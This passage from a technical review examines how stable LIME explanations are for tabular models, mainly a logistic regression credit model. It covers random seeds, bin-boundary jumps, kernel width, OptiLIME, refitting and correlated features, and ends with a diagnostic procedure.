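Published stability scores for DLIME conflict. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which introduces another method based on real rows, reports a Jaccard index of 1 for DLIME, compared with 0.79 for LIME in one setting with a neural network. But Chugh and colleagues report values between 0.12 and 0.41 for DLIME, the lowest or nearly the lowest among the methods they tested on tabular data. A method without randomness should score exactly 1. Chugh and colleagues describe DLIME as generating perturbations from clusters, so their version may have reintroduced random draws.

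### Choosing informative samples

EAGLE, the method of Chugh and colleagues that queries the model only on the most informative candidates, uses the same kind of Bayesian surrogate as BayesLIME. It starts with ten random samples and updates the surrogate after each new batch of ten, until it has used 500 queries. For each batch it picks the candidates z with the highest values of

π(z) × zᵀVz

where π(z) is the candidate's weight and V describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients and how the errors in different coefficients are related. The second factor is large if the candidate would reveal something about coefficients that are still uncertain, and the first favours candidates close to the instance. BayesLIME has an optional sampling rule with the same second factor but without the first.

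Chugh and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on 50 instances per dataset and compared the top five features across runs. The model was a random forest of 100 trees. The datasets included COMPAS, which contains data on reoffending.

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Census income | Gamma-ray telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
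| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

EAGLE was the most stable of these four methods on every tabular dataset. BayesLIME was no more stable than LIME, and GLIME was less stable than LIME, although it scored highest of any method on photographs. GLIME's advantage on images evidently doesn't carry over to tabular data, where the default kernel is wide and few samples get the tiny weights that GLIME avoids.

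Part of EAGLE's lead may come from its prior, which pulls the coefficients towards zero more strongly when there are more features. Chugh and colleagues found that a stronger prior made the explanations more consistent up to a point. Their theory assumes that the model's outputs are linear in the features apart from random noise, but a binned surrogate's residuals don't arise that way.

When queries are fast, EAGLE's extra running time would be better used to draw more random samples. In the 8.16 seconds that EAGLE needed per explanation on COMPAS, LIME could draw about 43,000 samples instead of 500, which would cut its sampling error by a factor of nine. BayesLIME took 14.6 seconds. When the kernel is wide, choosing the zeros and ones more carefully also helps little. Quartile bins give each binary feature a variance of 3/16, and the maximum is 1/4, so the best design would save only a quarter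 of the queries.

### What a fixed random seed does

The LIME package lets the user fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. With the same seed, data, settings and software version, LIME returns an identical explanation each time. A lender can therefore reproduce an explanation months later if an applicant disputes it.

A fixed seed makes the error repeatable without making it smaller. If a seed gives open accounts a coefficient of −0.003, every run with that seed will give the same value, although the limit is 0.007. About one seed in eight gives the wrong sign. A user could also try several seeds and keep the explanation that looks best. With 20 seeds, there is a 92% chance that at least one makes the applicant's open accounts appear to lower the risk.

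It is better to run LIME with, say, ten different seeds and report the average and the spread. The average has the same standard error as a single run with ten times as many samples, about 0.002 for the applicant, and the spread shows which signs and ranks are unreliable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses repeated seeds to measure how much LIME's attributions vary by chance, for a random forest on census data with 5,000 samples per explanation. The effect of changing a setting is meaningful only if it exceeds this chance variation. The study also finds that the surrogate's R² stays essentially constant while the attributions change, so a steady R² is not evidence that the explanation is stable.

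LIME's explanations can agree across seeds and still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants in the COMPAS data, and it kept selecting the same five features, including race and age. They took this consistency as a reason to trust the explanations, but another of their experiments shows why it is a weak reason. In that experiment, a decision tree divided an artificial dataset into six regions, with different features determining the label in each. In several regions, 100 runs of LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to divide the data and largely missed those that mattered locally. More samples or a fixed seed would have made the runs agree more closely, but still on the wrong features.

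## How explanations change with the input, the settings and the training data

Drawing more samples makes repeated runs of LIME agree, but it doesn't make the explanation robust to other changes. A small change in a borrower's debt, a different kernel width or a model fitted to different borrowers can each change the coefficients more than random sampling does.

### Jumps at bin boundaries

With the default bins, the instance affects LIME's coefficients only through the bins its feature values fall in. The table shows what happens to the coefficient for debt when the loan applicant's debt changes and the other two features stay the same.

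| Debt | Default probability | Exact attribution | LIME, log-odds | LIME, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 3.48 | 2.2 | 0.40 |

When the feature's value rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the exact attribution rises by a sixth, but LIME's log-odds coefficient quadruples. The coefficient then stays the same up to 2.9, while the exact attribution quadruples. LIME's coefficients approach these values as the number of samples grows, so a larger sample only makes the jump easier to see.

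Crossing a boundary can also reverse the sign of a feature's LIME weight, as it does when the applicant's income crosses the median. The exact attribution also changes sign there, but it passes smoothly through zero.

In the default model, about half of the borrowers have at least one feature within 0.1 standard deviations of a boundary. With ten features, the share would be about 90%. A small correction to a borrower's records could therefore change the explanation a great deal but hardly affect the prediction.

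*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* suggests using more bins, or none, if the exact value of a feature matters. More bins make the jumps smaller but more frequent. With deciles, the largest jump in the log-odds coefficient for debt falls from 1.7 to about 1.1, and the number of boundaries rises from three to nine.

### The local Lipschitz test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how sharply an explanation changes near an instance x. If e(x) is the list of attributions for x, the measure is

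L(x) = max of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change. Lower values mean more robust explanations. No particular value is ideal, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

They trained random forests on several standard datasets, sampled 200 test points from each (a figure caption gives 100) and set ε to 0.1. For each point, they used a search algorithm to look for the worst neighbour, with up to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, they found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. In a separate two-feature example, both methods were stable for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network.

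They also tested a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Tiny changes to its categorical features mean little, so they compared actual defendants from a test set of about 600 instead. They published the explanations for the pair with the highest ratio, which is the worst case and can be far from typical.

For the default model's log-odds, the test would give a ratio of at most 1.2 for the exact attributions, which is the size of the largest coefficient. LIME's ratio would be zero if the search could not reach a boundary. If it could, the ratio would have no upper limit, because the jump at the boundary stays the same size however close together the two inputs are. A jump of 1.7 gives a ratio of 17 at a distance of 0.1 and 170 at a distance of 0.01. LIME's result therefore depends largely on how close to the boundary the search gets.

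Sampling noise also raises the ratio. When LIME explains the log-odds with 5,000 samples, two runs for the same borrower typically differ by about 0.1 over the three coefficients. For two borrowers 0.01 apart, a difference of this size gives a ratio of about 10, even if they are in the same bins. The test should use the same random seed for both inputs so that they get the same draws.

Rahnama and colleagues' 2021 comparison gives average values for explanations of the log-odds. Local permutation importance (LPI) replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in the output.

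| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.621 | 0.441 | 0.896 |

LIME's value for logistic regression is almost 13 times SHAP's. The test compared each instance with three noisy copies, and the noise was large, with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of a standardised feature. At such distances, LIME's coefficients for numerical features should change only about a third more than the exact attributions, so jumps at quartile boundaries can't explain the gap. The 0/1 columns for categories may be responsible. If LIME treats such a column as a number, adding even a little positive noise to a 0 puts it in the same bin as a 1, as if the person had changed category.

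*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* suggests that bin boundaries may explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found, but also that bins provide some stability. One of its experiments used a model trained on wine data and compared LIME's explanations before and after the instance was moved within the same bins. Apart from sampling noise, the two explanations were indistinguishable.

Giving the same explanation for a range of feature values helps when the feature is measured imprecisely, since most small errors leave the explanation unchanged. But it also loses information, because borrowers with debts of 0.7 and 2.9 should not get the same explanation when the model treats them so differently.

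Turning binning off removes the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of C-LIME, their version without bins, is at most the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the draws. For the default model with σ = 1, the bound is 0.18, so the coefficients of two borrowers 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.018 in total. The bound holds in the limit of many samples.

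Very local explanations of a logistic regression are stable, even though the bound grows as σ shrinks. As σ approaches zero, C-LIME's coefficients approach the slopes of the probability, which for the default model never change faster than 0.20 per unit of distance. At σ = 0.1 the bound is 1.8, nine times that maximum. Agarwal and colleagues themselves found that C-LIME needed fewer samples to be robust when σ was small.

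### How the kernel width can change a sign

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows how much the kernel width can matter for a non-linear model. It reports 100 runs of LIME at each of a range of widths, with 1,000 samples per run, on a kernel regression trained on the wine data. All the coefficients were zero at a width of zero and settled at large widths. In between, the coefficient of one feature changed sign.

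Such a reversal can happen when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose being in the instance's bin for feature A raises the model's output by 0.2 if feature B is in the instance's bin too, and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. LIME's coefficient for A is a weighted average of the two effects:

coefficient = 0.2s − 0.1(1 − s) = 0.3s − 0.1

Here s is the share of the total weight given to samples that match the instance on B. With quartile bins and a very wide kernel, s is 0.25 and the coefficient is −0.025. At a kernel width of 0.5, s is 0.71 and the coefficient is 0.11. Both coefficients are correct averages, but they have opposite signs, so a reader who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about the other situation.

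The log-odds of a logistic regression contain no such interactions, so averaging with different weights gives the same result. Their binned coefficients therefore don't depend on the kernel width under the package's default distance.

For probabilities, the sigmoid introduces a mild interaction. The table shows the applicant's coefficients at several widths, including the effect of the ridge penalty.

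| Kernel width | Debt | Income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.40 | 0.04 | 9 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 5 |

As the width decreases to about 0.5, debt's coefficient stays almost constant and income's rises by about two thirds. Below that, the ridge penalty shrinks both. No coefficient changes sign for this applicant. But in a model where defaults are rare, income's coefficient can be close to zero, and then its sign can depend on the width.

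*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends fairly large kernel widths, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or change sign, and describes the default as satisfactory. This is good advice for a logistic regression with bins.

### OptiLIME's trade between stability and fit

*OptiLIME* chooses the kernel width systematically, by searching for the widest kernel that still achieves a required R², for example 0.9. Widening the kernel makes the fitted line's slope vary less between runs, because more samples carry substantial weight and they are more spread out. It also worsens the fit, because a straight line fits a smooth model better over a small region.

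OptiLIME searches for the width at which R² equals a target. It maximises a function that equals R² when R² is below the target and 2 × target − R² when R² is above it, so the function peaks at the target. The search algorithm tries some random widths, then concentrates on the promising ones.

The paper first tests the idea on a polynomial with one input, fitted to 20 points from y = x sin(x) + 10. As the kernel widened, R² fell steadily and the Coefficients Stability Index rose. Smooth curves that only fall or only rise matched the measurements closely, with average errors of 0.005 for R² and 0.026 for the index (on a scale from 0 to 1).

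The second test applies OptiLIME to a boosted-tree model that predicts the risk of death over 20 years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 people in the US health survey NHANES I. With a target of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The model was less linear around the younger person, so OptiLIME had to use a narrower kernel and the explanation was less stable. The two searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. A test on two people does not show how often the method produces a useful explanation.

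OptiLIME is of little help with a logistic regression. For the default model, there are three cases:

- **Log-odds without bins.** R² is 1 at every width, so there is nothing to trade.
- **Probabilities without bins.** R² is 0.99 at the default width and still about 0.93 for an infinitely wide kernel. A target of 0.9 therefore sets no limit, and OptiLIME would pick the widest kernel in its search range. If that is very wide, every borrower gets nearly the same coefficients: about 0.19, −0.13 and 0.02.
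- **Probabilities with bins.** As the kernel narrows, the applicant's R² rises from 0.52 to a little over 0.6 at a width of about 0.5, then falls towards zero. No width reaches 0.9.

With binned features, R² falls again when the kernel is very narrow, because the only samples left have identical binary features. Those features can't explain how the probability varies within the applicant's bins. The reasoning in OptiLIME that a narrower kernel gives a better fit applies only to unbinned features.

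### Scaling the features

How an analyst scales the features before fitting the model also appears to affect LIME's accuracy. Rahnama and colleagues scaled their 20 datasets in three ways and measured how well each explanation ranked the features of a logistic regression.

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.497 | 0.396 |
| Minimum 0 and maximum 1 | 0.15 | 0.397 |
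| Robust (less sensitive to outliers) | 0.315 | 0.618 |

Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 had very little effect on how well the models predicted. It should also have little direct effect on LIME, because quartile bins stretch along with the feature. But it changes the benchmark's correct answers, because the benchmark measures from zero rather than the mean, and scaling moves zero from each feature's average to its minimum. This probably explains part of LIME's drop from 0.497 to 0.15, but not necessarily all of it, because SHAP also measures from an average and its score didn't fall.

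### What refitting does to the coefficients

So far the model has stayed the same. A lender who refits it to new borrowers gets new coefficients, and every attribution changes with them. For a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, statistical theory says how large the changes are. With many training rows, the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is approximately

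Cov(β̂) ≈ (XᵀVX)⁻¹

Each row of X contains a 1 for the intercept followed by one training borrower's features, and V is a diagonal matrix of the borrowers' p(1 − p) values. The square roots of the diagonal of this covariance matrix are the standard errors that statistical software prints next to the coefficients. These standard errors are large when there are few borrowers or when most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

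If the default model were trained on 1,000 borrowers, the standard errors of its coefficients would be about 0.10 for debt, 0.09 for income and 0.08 for open accounts. The applicant's exact attribution for debt would be 1.8, with a standard error of about 0.15. The coefficient for open accounts is only 0.1, so its estimate would be negative in about one training set in ten.

This uncertainty carries over to LIME's default coefficients. Across training sets of 1,000 borrowers, the applicant's coefficient for debt would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, five times the sampling error of 0.006. Drawing 500,000 samples instead of 5,000 would make the sampling error negligible but would not reduce the standard deviation of 0.03.

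### Correlated features

The uncertainty grows quickly when features are correlated. Take two standardised features with correlation ρ, and replace p(1 − p) by its average v. With n borrowers, the part of XᵀVX for these two features is

nv × [1, ρ; ρ, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its inverse has 1/(nv(1 − ρ²)) on the diagonal, so correlation multiplies each standard error by

1/√(1 − ρ²)

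When two features have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the standard errors of their coefficients are 1/√0.0975, or about 3.2, times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated. A lender would need about ten times as many borrowers to estimate the coefficients as precisely as in the uncorrelated case.

The errors of the two coefficients are also strongly negatively correlated, so when one estimate is too high, the other is usually too low. Suppose loan size and monthly payment have a correlation of 0.95 and true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. With 1,000 borrowers and v = 0.16, as in the default model, the estimates behave as follows.

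| Quantity | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of loan size | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient of monthly payment | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the two | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Difference between the two | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The sum of the two coefficients is precise, so predictions for ordinary borrowers, whose loans and payments are large or small together, hardly change between training sets. But the difference between the coefficients is so imprecise that in about a third of training sets, monthly payment would get the larger one and loan size would look less important. Even with 10,000 borrowers, this would happen in about one training set in ten.

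A ridge penalty on the logistic regression makes the two coefficients less variable by pulling them towards each other. But if the model has only these two features, the penalty shrinks the true difference and the error in the difference by the same factor, so the wrong feature ranks first just as often as it would without the penalty.

LIME can't reveal any of this from a single fitted model, because the correlation is a property of the training data and can't be recovered from the model's outputs. LIME draws the features independently, so the surrogate can separate the two effects precisely, and BayesLIME's credible intervals would be narrow. Those intervals would describe uncertainty about what this model does, not about what a model fitted to other borrowers would do.

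In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove more generally that when features are collinear, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in a definite order. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings, each feature can rank first about half the time, so the official reason given to a rejected applicant depends on chance. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

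That figure does not apply directly to logistic regression, because the survey mostly concerns boosted trees retrained on the same data with a different random seed. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood to the same data normally has a single solution, so changing the seed does not change the fitted model. Its rankings become unstable only when the data or the fitting choices change.

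### Bootstrap refits

Lenders rarely have several independent training sets, but they can imitate them with the bootstrap. The analyst draws n rows at random from the n training rows, with replacement, so some borrowers appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then refits the model to these rows, explains the same applicant again, and repeats this, say, 200 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the explanation would vary between real training sets.

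*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses this procedure as a benchmark for a method that needs less computation and gives an interval for each attribution without retraining. *RoSHAP* (2026) ranks features by resampling the data and refitting the model. A feature ranks high if it contributes often and its attributions are large and vary little between refits. The paper was motivated by a gene dataset in which the top features changed with the split between training and test data.

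For a logistic regression, an analyst can bootstrap the exact attributions without LIME. If the analyst does use LIME, the bins should come from the original training data in every refit, because otherwise the bin boundaries change along with the model. With 1,000 borrowers, the upper quartile of debt has a standard error of about 0.04, so a borrower with a debt of 0.70 would drop into the third bin in more than a quarter of the refits. In those refits, the log-odds coefficient would fall from about 2.2 to about 0.5 for a reason unrelated to the model.

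Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and treating two features as tied if

|average difference| / (standard deviation / √M) < 1.96

where M is the number of models. Passing this test means that the order of the averages is reliable. It doesn't mean that single models agree. With 25 models, a pair of features can pass even if about 35% of the models rank them the other way round.

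Averaging also helps less with a bootstrapped logistic regression than with boosted trees. Averaging over trees retrained with new seeds reduces the randomness that the algorithm itself adds. Bootstrap samples all come from the same borrowers, so the average of the models fitted to them is close to the original fit and contains the same error. The bootstrap can therefore measure the uncertainty but not reduce it, which requires more data.

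### Evidence from refitted models

Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, provides the most detailed recent evidence on logistic regression. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 ridge penalty strengths and 100 splits of the data. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they relied on different genes. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits under a strong penalty and in none under a weak one. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits under a strong penalty and 87 under a weak one.

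These differences are systematic, whereas the covariance formula describes random variation. A very strong penalty ranks genes mainly by how each one varies with the outcome on its own, while a weak penalty accounts for what the other genes already explain. The choice of penalty therefore determines which genes the explanation names, though an analyst who picks it by accuracy alone may hardly notice the choice.

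Averaging the explanations over many penalties did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated analysts who tried a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes in the averaged explanation. The reported list shared 41 genes with the list from the closest single model. Which model was closest depended mostly on where the analyst had centred the range. None of the 50 simulated reports included HMGCS2.

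Bensmail also reconstructed a published workflow for finding biomarkers and refitted it to 20 resamples of its patients. None of the top 50 genes in the averaged explanation was in the top 50 of all 20 refits, and the closest refit had only 23 of them in its top 50. Gene data are an extreme case because they have many strong correlations and far more features than most credit models use.

The problem also occurs with fewer features. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared the models within an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. This is expected, because the two pressures tend to be correlated.

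There is less evidence on the effect of training sample size. *Step2*, a student project, refitted a logistic regression for diabetes on between 10% and 100% of 615 training rows, five times at each size. The attributions mostly varied less with more data, as the theory predicts. The project calls them LIME explanations, but its code runs a different method, Break Down. The result for 100% is also uninformative, because all five refits used the same rows and so produced the same model.

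### A test that separates the causes

An analyst can find out which kind of change matters for a given explanation by varying one thing at a time.

1. **Random draws.** Keep the model, instance and settings fixed, and run LIME with ten seeds. The standard deviation of each coefficient is the sampling noise.
2. **Input.** Using the same ten seeds, so that most of the noise cancels, move each feature up and down by a realistic error, such as the rounding in the lender's records.
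3. **Settings.** Return to the original instance and, with the same seeds, try half and twice the kernel width, and deciles instead of quartiles. Check whether any sign or important rank changes.
4. **Training data.** Return to the original settings and fix one seed. Refit the model to 200 bootstrap samples, keeping the original bins, and calculate the standard deviation of each coefficient.

With three features, this takes about 300 runs of LIME, or roughly 15 seconds for a small logistic regression. For the applicant, with 1,000 training borrowers, the results would include these:

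| Change | Debt (originally 0.40) | Income (originally 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| New random draws | ±0.006 | ±0.006 |
| Income lower by 0.2 | hardly changes | 0.25 |
| Kernel width of 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Refitted model | ±0.03 | ±0.004 |

For debt, the training data are the main source of uncertainty, and only training on more borrowers would reduce it. For income, the main problem is the bin boundary at −0.67, since a slightly lower income makes the coefficient five times as large. Turning binning off would remove that jump. Drawing more samples would reduce only the figures in the first row.
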